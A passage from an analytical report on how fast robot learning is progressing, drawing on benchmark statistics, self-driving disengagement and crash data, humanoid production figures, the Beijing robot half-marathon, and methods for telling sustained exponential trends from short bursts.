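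These limits apply to several of the results above. RoboDojo runs ten attempts per task, so if a policy succeeds in five, the confidence interval for its success rate on that task is 24% to 76%. Its combined result over 180 attempts is more informative. In simulation, *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports 93.4% for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO's longer tasks, with an interval of 90.9% to 95.3%, which includes the published score of 94.5%.

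### The Toyota Research Institute's comparison

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by a team at the Toyota Research Institute, shows how much testing it takes to measure differences between robot policies properly. The team trained a model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations of many tasks, then trained copies of it further on individual tasks. It compared each copy with a policy trained from scratch on that task alone. The comparison took 1,800 attempts on physical robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. Tasks ranged from putting a kiwi in the middle of a table to coring and slicing an apple.

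On the physical robots, the team ran every policy once from each starting arrangement, in random order, and the operator did not know which policy was running. Between attempts, the operator restored the arrangement by matching the live camera image to a picture of the intended scene. Each policy got 50 attempts per task and condition on the physical robots and usually 200 in simulation.

The operators also recorded milestones, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple, because a success rate alone doesn't separate attempts that nearly succeeded from those in which the robot never moved. Other staff checked about 27% of the recorded attempts and disagreed about success in 2.3% of them. The team used stricter statistical tests when comparing several policies so that the extra comparisons would not produce more false differences.

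Broad training helped, but much of the benefit appeared only when conditions changed. Of 16 simulated tasks included in the broad training, the further-trained model was clearly better than the single-task policy on three under ordinary conditions and on ten with new lighting, textures and camera positions. On five new physical tasks, it had a clearly higher success rate on two and made clearly more progress on four.

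In simulation, the broadly trained model also matched the single-task policy on a new task with less than 30% as many demonstrations. When setting a breakfast table with a physical robot, it did better with 15% of the demonstrations than the single-task policy did with all of them. Performance rose smoothly as the team added broad training data. Without further training on the task, however, the broadly trained model was not consistently better than the single-task policies.

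Rivière and Denain accurately summarise the study as finding that the pretrained model matched or beat the specialists on nearly all tasks, but "matched" includes inconclusive results. Of the comparisons on the 16 simulated tasks under ordinary conditions, 12 had no clear winner, even with about 200 attempts per policy. A laboratory that ran only 20 attempts could have reported a win for either side.

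The Toyota team warns that, for this reason, many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. It also found that details such as how engineers scale the input data often matter more than the network's design. The team discovered a scaling error in its own training only after the tests. A smaller check in simulation suggested that the error made little difference under ordinary conditions.

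Training the same policy twice can produce different results, and even this study did not repeat its training runs often enough to measure that variation. The team also chose difficult tasks, aiming for success rates near 50%, where differences are easiest to see. The success rates are therefore a poor measure of how capable robots were in 2025, and they could serve as the starting point for a trend only if someone repeated the same tasks later.

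### Which scores can measure a rate of progress

A benchmark can support a claim about the rate of progress if its tasks stay the same, its best scores are well below the maximum, and researchers have tested models from several years on it. LIBERO has scores from enough years, but its best scores are now too close to the maximum. CALVIN is close to having the same problem. The best scores on the real-robot benchmarks are still low enough, but most of these benchmarks have existed for about a year or less.

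LIBERO-Plus comes closest among the simulated benchmarks. It dates from October 2025, but researchers have tested older models on it, so the scores cover models going back to 2024. The first four scores below come from Fei and colleagues, and the last two from *ΔWAM* (2026).

| Model | First published | LIBERO-Plus score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | June 2024 | 15.6% | −1.69 |
| π0 | October 2024 | 53.6% | 0.14 |
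| π0-FAST | January 2025 | 61.6% | 0.47 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | February 2025 | 69.6% | 0.83 |
| π0.5 | April 2025 | 85.7% | 1.79 |
| ΔWAM | October 2026 | 87.8% | 1.97 |

The log-odds rose by about 3.5 in the ten months to April 2025 and by only 0.2 in the 18 months after that. Saturation does not explain the slowdown, since ΔWAM still fails one attempt in eight. The series may miss some recent progress, because Wizwand lists a score of 92.8%, which would halve π0.5's failures. Even with that score, the log-odds would have risen by less than 0.8 since April 2025.

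Some of the early gain came from a one-time change. OpenVLA used a single fixed camera, and OpenVLA-OFT added one on the robot's wrist. Without the wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT scored 55.8% instead of 69.6%.

The LIBERO-Plus scores therefore fit a burst of progress better than steady exponential growth, but they cover only short simulated tasks that the policies had already trained on in unaltered form. No benchmark yet offers a comparable series of scores for physical robots. RoboArena could provide one if its evaluators kept testing policies from 2025 against new ones on the same type of arm for several more years.

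## How fast robots improve outside the laboratory

Self-driving cars have a longer public record than most other robots that learn. For years, drivers and regulators have recorded how far the cars travel before a person has to take over. Robots that handle objects have no comparable record, so the evidence for them is mostly one-off assessments, production figures and public contests.

### Driving compared with software

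*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025 by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, compares the pace of AI progress in several fields. Its measure is the 50% time horizon, the time a person would need for a task that an AI system completes half the time. For software, science questions and competition mathematics, the time horizon was doubling every two to six months. For Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-supervised system, METR found about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. Over five years, doubling every 20 months gives an eightfold gain, while doubling every four months gives a gain of more than 32,000-fold.

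The driving figure comes from a website where Tesla owners report how FSD performs. According to Fortune (2025), drivers log each problem on the car's screen during a trip, encouraged by weekly recognition for the most active. METR used the average distance between disengagements, the moments when the driver takes over. METR excluded software versions with few miles, gave city and highway miles equal weight, and converted distance into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. An hour of driving without a disengagement counts as success at an hour-long task.

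If failures occur at a constant rate, with k minutes between them on average, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). This chance is one half when

t = k · ln 2 ≈ 0.69k

A car that averages 60 minutes between disengagements therefore has a 50% time horizon of about 42 minutes. The factor of 0.69 and the assumed speeds are the same for every version, so they affect the level of the curve but not its doubling time.

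Drivers' choice of trips can affect the estimated doubling time. METR points out that people may use FSD only where they know it works well. The data understate progress if drivers try harder roads as the software improves, and overstate it if they learn which junctions to avoid. METR considers the choice of company a bigger problem, because the robotaxi operator Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla but doesn't publish the figures needed for the calculation. The 20-month doubling time therefore applies to Tesla's product, not to the best driving software of the time.

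The measured rate of improvement also depends on the starting point. An earlier article in Fortune (2025) examined Elon Musk's claim of "exponential improvement" in FSD. The older version in the comparison included builds that still used hand-written rules for highway driving. The highway gain looked much more linear when counted from the switch to a neural network. In cities, the distance between critical interventions had risen only from 21 to 40 miles.

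METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, which is a weaker claim than that progress was exponential everywhere. METR fits its trends only to systems that beat all earlier ones, so setbacks don't show. Converting percentages into time horizons also removes the ceiling at 100%. And METR thinks researchers may prefer to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. When growth is slow, an exponential is also hard to tell from a straight line. At 0.6 doublings a year, a car improves about 3.5-fold in three years. A straight line between the same end points would be at most about 20% above the exponential, which is probably less than the scatter in volunteers' reports.

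### Tesla's figures in 2026

In *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, Roth analysed the same volunteers' data up to June 2026, counting only critical disengagements. The FSD Community Tracker defines these as safety problems, such as a likely collision or a missed red light; a wrong lane doesn't count.

| FSD version | Miles per critical disengagement |
|---|---|
| 10.12.2 | 128 |
| 11.4.4 | 208 |
| 12.6.4 | 209 |
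| 13.2.9 | 395 |
| 14.2.2.5 | 1,051 |
| Version 14 as a whole, June 2026 | 1,950 |

Roth fitted an exponential to these six values and got a doubling time of 0.97 years, much shorter than METR's 20 months. The fit gives each value twice the weight of the one before, so the last row accounts for about half the total weight. That row is the least comparable, because it combines several releases while the others each describe one. The gain from version 13.2.9 is 4.9-fold when measured to version 14 as a whole and 2.7-fold when measured to 14.2.2.5.

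Small samples can badly distort these figures. Version 14.1 appeared to reach 9,300 city miles per critical disengagement, but the figure fell sharply with the next release. Roth traced the peak to a handful of drives by people with early access. Among 17 drivers with usable data on both versions 13 and 14, the share of drives without a critical disengagement rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points. The share of drives without any disengagement fell in version 14.3, so the count METR used may have worsened while the count of critical disengagements did not.

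Roth expects FSD to reach about 48,000 miles per critical disengagement around 2031, with a range of 2030 to 2033. Roth estimates that Waymo was at this level when it removed its safety drivers. The range looks too narrow, because Roth's 90% interval for the distance spans a factor of about 100 by 2032, which is more than six years of progress at one doubling a year. At the June 2026 rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have to prevent a dangerous situation about six times a year.

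### Test cars and robotaxis

California requires companies to report disengagements of their test cars. Waymo's average distance between disengagements rose from 5,600 miles in 2017 to 11,000 in 2018 (Robohub, *What do California disengagement reports tell us?*, 2019) and 29,945 in 2020 (Crowe, *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, 2021). From 2017 to 2020, it doubled about every 15 months. In 2025 it was only 19,234 miles, according to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*.

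Waymo's cars did not necessarily get worse. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) explains that companies don't have to report disengagements from commercial operation, so the figures leave out the service that already works well enough to sell. A company may also be testing new vehicles or harder routes. The department says it did not design the reports to compare companies and plans to replace them with data on events such as hard braking, stranded vehicles and traffic violations.

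Waymo publishes a different measure, which compares its driverless cars' crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas. The table shows how much lower Waymo's rate was. The first two rows come from Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer* and EVMagz, and the others from Waymo's updates.

| Driverless miles | Data up to | Crashes with serious injuries | Crashes with airbag deployment | All crashes with injuries |
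|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 22 million | – | – | 84% fewer | 73% fewer |
| 96 million | June 2025 | 91% fewer | 79% fewer | – |
| 170 million | – | 92% fewer | 83% fewer | 82% fewer |
| 220 million | March 2026 | 94% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |
| 271 million | June 2026 | 95% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |

Waymo's cumulative mileage nearly tripled in the year to June 2026, doubling about every eight months. Mileage doesn't measure how well Waymo drives, and a cumulative total keeps rising even when weekly mileage doesn't grow. Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week when its total reached 170 million, and the five cities in its data averaged about 3.9 million a week from April to June 2026.

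The crash figures show a large advantage over human drivers but little recent improvement. They are averages over all miles driven so far, so they change slowly. Still, if the rate of injury crashes had halved after the first 170 million miles, the overall reduction would have reached about 85%. Waymo (2026) reported 82% in March and again for June. The improvement for serious injuries is based on very few crashes. Waymo counts 55 fewer than expected, a 95% reduction, which leaves about three.

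Better software may also have fewer crashes left to prevent, because a driverless car can't always stop another driver from running into it. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and nearly half of its roughly 183 injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports the company's main finding but notes that the public databases make such comparisons difficult.

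### Which tasks robots can do

Rivière and Denain assessed 14 tasks for Epoch AI in February 2026. They looked for evidence of reliability, speed, cost and transfer, then placed each task on one of five levels.

| Level | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Separate skills work under severe constraints | Connecting cables in a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
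| Validated in lab | Most of the required skills work fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do the work in a limited area or role | Delivering food, carrying a person through a building |
| Production deployment | Companies use the robots commercially, with proven value | Picking varied warehouse items, underwater inspection |

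Navigation is furthest along because it tolerates small errors. A robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Warehouse picking works because the company can arrange the building around the robot, and Amazon's Vulcan arm calls a person when it can't handle an item. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time, possibly 99.9%. A robot in a home can't make large errors or rely on a fixed layout.

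Robots typically take three to ten times as long as people to do a task. Rivière and Denain argue that long working hours make up for this, which is true only near the fast end of the range. In a 20-hour day, a robot that takes three times as long does the equivalent of 6.7 hours of human work, close to a full shift, while one that takes ten times as long does two hours. Slowness matters less at home, because nobody has to wait while the robot folds the laundry.

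Rivière and Denain consider transfer the main bottleneck. Physical Intelligence showed a robot unlocking a door, but the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, so it had probably trained on that particular lock. A robot that can open only one door is of little use to a customer with a different lock. Laundry is one of the exceptions, as the company's π0.6 model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home it had not trained in.

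### Towels and flat-pack furniture

Commercial towel folding shows how well a robot can perform without much transfer. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. The company's robots then folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. DYNA says its robot folds napkins at about 60% of a person's speed. But the robot averaged about one napkin every 100 seconds, so by that estimate a person would take about a minute per napkin, which seems slow.

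Rivière and Denain asked whether a robot could assemble a model of IKEA dressing table it had not trained on, in at most four times the time an average person needs. In the closest attempt, at Berkeley, a robot held planks in place while a person did all the screwing. The robot could handle only one type of plank, and the researchers had fitted the last plank with special handles.

Towels are nearly identical, each fold takes a few movements, and a robot that folds one badly loses only the time it takes to refold it. A dressing table has many different parts, and a panel fitted backwards can spoil every later step. The success rate for towels is therefore weak evidence of how soon robots will assemble furniture.

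Since February, robots have become more reliable at fixed tasks, if GEN-1's reported 99% success rates are right. GEN-1.5's 59% success rate after one demonstration is a step towards transfer, but it is far below what a customer would accept. Self-driving cars have spread further, and in August Waymo opened its service to everyone in Dallas and Houston. None of these results involves unfamiliar furniture or complete recipes, the two tasks on the lowest level. Epoch's levels could also be used to measure the rate of progress, but only if someone rated the same tasks again by the same criteria.

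### Reliability over many steps

A robot can learn new tasks quickly and still be too unreliable to do any of them commercially. If a task has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n. A 20-step task succeeds 82% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, and 98% of the time if each step is 99.9% reliable. To complete 99% of attempts, the robot can fail only about once in 2,000 steps. A test of 20 attempts is far too small to measure a failure rate that low.

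Steps are not fully independent in practice, and a robot that notices its mistakes can recover. Suppose it detects every failed step and gets a second try with the same chance of success. At 99% per try, the chance of failing a step falls to one in 10,000, and the robot completes a 20-step task 99.8% of the time. A second try helps less when the cause of the first failure is still there, such as a cable the gripper can't hold, and it doesn't help at all if the first try broke the glass the robot was handling.

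How reliable a robot has to be depends on what a failure costs. If a success saves s minutes of human work and a failure costs c minutes, the average gain per attempt is

p·s − (1 − p)·c

which is positive only if p is above c/(s + c). For a towel that takes as long to refold as to fold, the threshold is 50%. If a failure costs 50 times what a success saves, the threshold is 98%. METR (2026) gives a similar figure, noting that some tasks need success rates of 98% or more to be worth automating.

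In the second case, improving from 50% to 90% would look impressive on a benchmark but produces no useful work, while improving from 99% to 99.9% nearly doubles the gain per attempt. Robots that improve at a steady rate may therefore remain unsold for years and then spread quickly once they cross the threshold. A sudden rise in deployment doesn't necessarily mean that robots have started to learn faster.

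METR points out that when an AI system needs half as many interventions, its remaining failures will probably be more complicated, so each one will take more human work. Doubling the system's time horizon would then save less than half the labour.

### Humanoid production

Sales of humanoid robots have grown faster than any of the driving figures. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots of each type manufacturers made in 2025 and how fast production had grown since 2022.

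| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Drones | About 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | 42 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | 98 months |

Production growth is a poor guide to robots' skill. A six-month doubling time implies only about 250 humanoids in 2022, and growth from such a small base is easy to sustain for a while. Denain and Rivière also say that most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, since the robots can do little useful work. Robotic arms, which do a great deal of useful work in car and electronics factories, have the longest doubling time in the table.

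Money and manufacturing explain much of the growth. Chinese companies, for example, sell four-legged robots for over 90% less than the American maker Boston Dynamics, with the cheapest at about $1,600. Better walking policies presumably helped sell both types, but the production figures don't measure this effect.

Hardware will also limit the trend. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, gears that trade a motor's speed for turning force. Current output of the scarcest kinds would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would reach that level in two and a half years and about 16 million a year by 2030. Denain and Rivière think that even with a huge surge in demand at the end of 2027, making more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. They consider 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable. The hours of paid work that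 humanoids do without human help would be a better measure of what they have learned than the number produced.

### The Beijing half-marathon

In April 2026, Flash, a humanoid built by the phone maker Honor, ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The human record was 57 minutes and 20 seconds (Yang and Li, 2026, *Robots outrun humans at Beijing half marathon*). The first race, a year earlier, was won in 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, *Humanoid robot outruns humans at half-marathon in Beijing*).

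The winner's average speed rose 3.2-fold between the two races, from 7.9 to 25.1 kilometres an hour, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. That pace can't last, because another such gain would have the 2027 winner running at 80 kilometres an hour.

Much of the improvement came from the robot's body. An Honor engineer told PBS that Flash had legs about 95 centimetres long, modelled on those of top athletes, and a powerful liquid-cooling system. Longer legs allow longer strides, and cooling lets the motors work hard for most of an hour without overheating, but neither requires the robot to learn anything. Globeistan's *Humanoid robot wins half marathon* also reports that 102 teams entered, about five times as many as in 2025. The best of 102 teams will usually be faster than the best of 20, even if the average team is no better.

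Learned control may well have contributed, because a robot has to keep its balance at that speed on a course with more than ten types of terrain (Beijing Municipal Government, *Who is Winner?*, 2026). Flash also navigated without human steering. But people steered 29 of the 47 finishers, even though, according to Macao News, the organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2 to encourage autonomy.

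Reliability improved much less than speed. Six of about 20 teams (30%) finished in 2025 and 46% finished in 2026, on a course that thousands of amateur runners complete. To find out how much of the speed gain came from learning, engineers could train a new policy for the body of the 2025 winner and have it run the course again.

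## How to test for exponential growth and tell a sustained trend from a burst

The estimate that the winning speed in the Beijing half-marathon doubles every seven months comes from only two races. A test of exponential growth needs many measurements of the same quantity. Researchers also have to make most decisions about the test before seeing the results, because each decision can change the answer.

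### Decisions to make before measuring

Suppose a laboratory wants to find out whether robots learn to plug in a network cable faster every year. It has to choose a quantity to measure, such as the hours of practice an arm needs, and a skill level, such as 95% success over 200 attempts. It has to keep the cable, socket and type of arm the same, along with the resources, for example 20 demonstrations, one particular graphics card and a week of tuning. It also has to set the test dates in advance, say every six months from 2027 to 2032, and publish every result.

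If the laboratory always starts from the newest pretrained vision-language model, part of any gain will come from advances outside robotics. It could run each test twice, once with the newest model and once with a fixed model from 2027, and compare the two trends.

The next step is to plot the logarithm of the result against the date. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line,

ln y = a + b·t

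where y is sample efficiency and t is the date in years. The doubling time is ln 2/b. The standard error of b is

s/√Σ(t − t̄)²

where s is the typical distance of a measurement from the line and t̄ is the average date. Spreading the measurements over more years therefore helps more than adding measurements within one year.

The laboratory calculates an interval for b and converts both ends to doubling times. Suppose sample efficiency doubles every 12 months, and single measurements typically miss the line by a factor of 1.5. After two years and five measurements, a typical 95% interval for b would still include zero, so the laboratory could not rule out no progress. After five years and 11 measurements, the interval for the doubling time would run from about 10 to 16 months.

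### Straight lines, S-curves and broken lines

A straight line can look convincing until someone tries other curves. An S-curve has the form

y = C/(1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

where C is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t0 is the date at which y reaches half the ceiling. The curve falls behind a pure exponential by exactly the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 10% of the ceiling it is 10% lower, which measurement error can easily hide. At half the ceiling it is 50% lower.

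A ceiling is therefore almost impossible to estimate from early data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this as a reason for not fitting S-curves to its software results, because small differences in the data would produce very different ceilings.

A broken line allows growth to change at a date t*. After that date, the formula becomes

ln y = a + b·t + c + d·(t − t*)

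Here c is a sudden jump and d is a change in the growth rate. A sudden burst gives a positive c, while d is zero if growth returns to its earlier rate and negative if progress stops. A lasting acceleration gives a positive d. Some bursts last a year or two and look the same as a lasting acceleration until the fast growth ends.

A curve with more adjustable parameters can nearly always fit past data more closely, so a fair comparison tests curves on later data that was not used to fit them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve this way for AI models. Epoch fitted each curve to the results up to a certain date, used it to predict later results, and then repeated the process, adding one result to the fit each time. It decided in advance to rank the curves by their average error over the following six months. To check how robust the ranking was,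 Epoch left out single results or short stretches of data, and kept every curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these checks.

Several curves can fit the same data but give very different forecasts. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves, one of which levels off, to METR's measurements of the length of software task that AI models can do. All four match the data about equally well, even when they are tested on results left out of the fit one at a time. But the curve that levels off almost never reaches tasks that would take a person a month, while the other three all reach them eventually.

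### How forecast errors grow

Progress is irregular, so forecasts will have errors even if they use the right curve. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large these errors should be for the costs of technologies. They treated the logarithm of a cost as a random walk with drift, which changes each year by an average amount μ plus a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks are permanent, so a bad year leaves the cost higher in every later year than it would have been.

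A forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. The expected squared error is roughly

K²(τ + τ²/m)

In the brackets, τ accounts for future shocks, and τ²/m accounts for the error in the estimate of μ, which affects every year of the forecast. For a forecast five years ahead, the formula gives K²(5 + 5), or 10K², when m = 5, and K²(5 + 1.25), or 6.25K², when m = 20. The fifteen extra years of data remove most of the error from estimating μ but none of the error from future shocks.

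The forecaster must also estimate K from the same data, which multiplies the result by (m − 1)/(m − 3) and raises the two values to 20 and about 7 times the estimated K².

Technologies that improved faster were less predictable. On average, K was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in the logarithm of the cost. If a cost halves every year, K is about 0.55 and the forecast is a 32-fold fall in five years. The typical error in that forecast is a factor of 4 if m = 20 and nearly 12 if m = 5.

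Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer. They made over 6,000 forecasts from past dates, each covering up to 20 years and using only the previous six years of costs. The errors grew with τ as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implies. Good and bad years tend to come in runs. A version of the formula that allows for this matched the errors well, although Farmer and Lafond had chosen the strength of the effect to match them. For the five-year example, this version gives roughly 33K² and 12K². The first figure is crude because the approximation works poorly with so few years.

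Forecast errors fell as Farmer and Lafond increased the record from 4 to 16 yearly changes. Tests with up to 35 changes gave similar results, although only five technologies had records that long. Over long periods, progress was slightly slower than predicted, though for forecasts of up to 11 years the difference could be due to chance.

These results are encouraging for technologies that are known to be improving. But Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly become cheaper, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. For robot skill, steady improvement is what we are trying to establish. Their method also estimates μ from only the first and last cost in each window, which makes sense if shocks are permanent. It works badly for robot results because one unusually small model or lucky test does little to predict the next result.

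Forecasting from the total number of robots built or hours recorded, instead of from the date, may improve predictions only slightly. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on time with forecasts based on the total number of units produced. The two usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, and the ones based on production were only slightly better.

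### Fourteen robot models, many growth rates

Epoch AI's data include 14 leading robotic manipulation models, each in the top five for training compute when it was released. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of their compute gives growth of 4.4 times a year, almost the same as Epoch's own line. The standard 90% interval runs from 2.2 to 8.8 times a year, or a doubling time of about 4 to 11 months.

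| Models included | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 leading models | 4.4 times | 5.6 months |
| Without CLIPort | 4.0 times | 6.0 months |
| Without Inner Monologue and PaLM-SayCan | 4.4 times | 5.6 months |
| Same, with the top-five rule applied again | 3.8 times | 6.2 months |
| All 26 models in the dataset | 2.9 times | 7.8 months |
| Leading models from 2022 onwards | 1.7 times | 16 months |
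| Only QT-Opt (June 2018) and RT-2 (July 2023) | 8.1 times | 4.0 months |
| Only OpenAI's robot hand (August 2018) and RT-2 | 4.9 times | 5.3 months |
| Only RT-2 and the fine-tuned Cosmos model (June 2025) | 1.6 times | 17 months |

The growth rates based on two models are the least reliable. OpenAI's robot hand came out five weeks after QT-Opt and used 16 times as much compute, so starting with the hand instead of QT-Opt cuts the growth rate from 8.1-fold to 4.9-fold a year. GR00T-N1.5 has the same release date as the Cosmos model, but ending with GR00T-N1.5 instead would show almost no growth since RT-2. The compute record did not grow after the summer of 2022.

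Inner Monologue and PaLM-SayCan, which set that record, are outliers, but removing them barely changes the slope because they came out near the middle of the period and raise the line without tilting it. If the top five are then reselected without them, six smaller models qualify and growth falls to 3.8 times a year. The top-five rule itself makes the line steeper, because it includes every model at the start, however small, and only very large ones later. Using all 26 models avoids this problem, but the line then describes typical models in the dataset instead of the largest.

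A test on later data suggests a slowdown. A line through the 11 leading models released by the end of 2023 rises about sixfold a year. It overestimates the three leading models of 2025 by factors of about 6, 14 and 38. A flat line at the average level of the leading models from July 2022 to October 2023 is within a factor of four of all three. But the test covers only three models, two of them released on the same day, and the flat line's start date was chosen with the results already known.

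Researchers use a break test to check whether a change in growth is larger than chance would produce. They fit one line to all the data, then separate lines to the data before and after a given date, and compare the squared errors. Two lines always fit at least as well as one. With 14 models, using two lines removes about a sixth of the squared error on average even if the growth rate never changed.

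The data don't show a break at the start of 2023, because the models before that date are so scattered. Splitting the series there gives an apparent slowdown in growth from 5.4 times a year to 1.3, but the split removes only 7% of the squared error, less than expected by chance.

Splitting it between May and July 2022 removes 53%. With the split, compute grows by a factor of only 1.3 a year before the break and 1.1 a year after it, with a jump of about 1,500-fold in between. The slow growth before the jump depends on CLIPort, whose entry probably leaves out most of the compute that went into it. Without CLIPort, the growth before the jump would be a factor of 3.1 a year.

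If a researcher had named this break in advance, chance would produce such a large improvement only about 2% of the time, but the date comes from looking at the data. There are nine ways to split the 14 models with at least three on each side, and a search through all nine could find an equally convincing break by chance up to 21% of the time. To get the exact figure, a researcher would simulate many series with steady growth and the same scatter, search each for its best break, and count how many of those breaks are at least as convincing as this one.

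The jump is more believable than the test alone would suggest, because it has a known cause. In the summer of 2022, Google connected its robots to PaLM, and Epoch's rule counts all of PaLM's training compute. Even so, 14 scattered models are too few to rule out steady growth.

### Different starting dates for the same trend

METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, has a much better data record than any measure in robotics. Its doubling time still depends heavily on the first year included. The table shows what each doubling time in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) would mean for the following year.

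| Models released | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The shorter doubling times could reflect a real acceleration, but starting the fit later leaves fewer models, which makes the slope less certain. METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the period since 2023, but none for the period since 2024.

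The choice of tasks also affects the measured growth rate. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, mainly because METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks. With the new task set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the early estimates and raising the later ones made the trend line steeper, although the models had not changed.

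The newest models strongly affect the slope and are the hardest to measure. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. If the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate would have fallen to nine hours, even though the model would have done better. This is because METR fits a curve in which success declines with task length. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve and push its 50% point towards longer tasks.

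Using only the tasks that METR keeps private would lower the estimate to 7 hours and 11 minutes. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, ahead of the choice of curve. A lead author at METR has also written that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

Later data support the middle row of the table. Poleg, who publishes charts on the website Old/New, puts METR's doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, using results up to April 2026. The rate was therefore almost unchanged after a few more months. This is only weak evidence against a very short burst because, as *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out, the trend is visible over several years, but noise hides it over shorter periods.

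### The break of 2024

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the rates at about 8 points a year before the speedup and 15 after it.

The early scores are uncertain, and Epoch advises caution with those from before 2023. Even GPT-4's score from March 2023 has an interval of 115 to 133, which spans more than a year of progress at the later rate. If the early scores are wrong, so are the estimates of the rate before the break and the size of the acceleration.

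The date of the break is also unsettled. Another analysis by Epoch AI dates the faster trend from September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out. It gives 14 points a year for the best reasoning models and 6 for models without this ability. For METR's time horizons, Epoch's test puts the break in October 2024, but *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* reports a fit that puts it in February or March 2024. If that fit is right, the acceleration began about half a year before the first reasoning model came out, so reasoning could not have started it.

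Epoch's comparison of eight curves gives stronger evidence, because it tests them on later data. Progress sped up on three of the four measures: the index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics tests. The best fit for these three used separate lines for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. By the definitions above, this is a burst followed by a faster trend, at least until the data end.

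The fourth measure, a programming test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their training on such conditions. Its results also start only about a year before the first reasoning models, so a break in the trend would be hard to detect.

Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not be general. The measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, so companies can use reinforcement learning on a large scale. A robot folding a shirt gets no such automatic check. The 2024 acceleration is therefore poor evidence that robots also began to learn faster that year.

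A test for a single break can also miss real changes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that progress may speed up gradually, with no particular date at which the faster rate begins.

### What causes bursts

A statistical test can show that progress sped up, but the cause of the speedup is usually a better guide to whether it will last. Each common cause of a burst leaves evidence that other researchers can check.

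| Cause | Sign | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A one-off tool | Each group gains once, when it adopts the tool | Simulation on graphics cards cut ANYmal's training on flat ground from four hours to four minutes |
| A larger budget | The gain shrinks when old and new systems get the same resources | Atari scores doubled every 12 months with any number of frames and every 23 months with a fixed number |
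| Tuning to a test | Scores drop when testers change the details | Policies that scored above 90% on LIBERO failed when objects moved |
| Repaired software | Old systems also improve when researchers rerun them with the repair | METR's correction of a fitting mistake changed its estimates for models that had not changed |
| Selective publication | Complete records or independent repeats give lower results | A few early drives gave Tesla's version 14.1 a peak that disappeared with the next release |

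A correction can also lower results. METR's reduced the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less, so a trend fitted to the uncorrected values would have slightly overstated growth.

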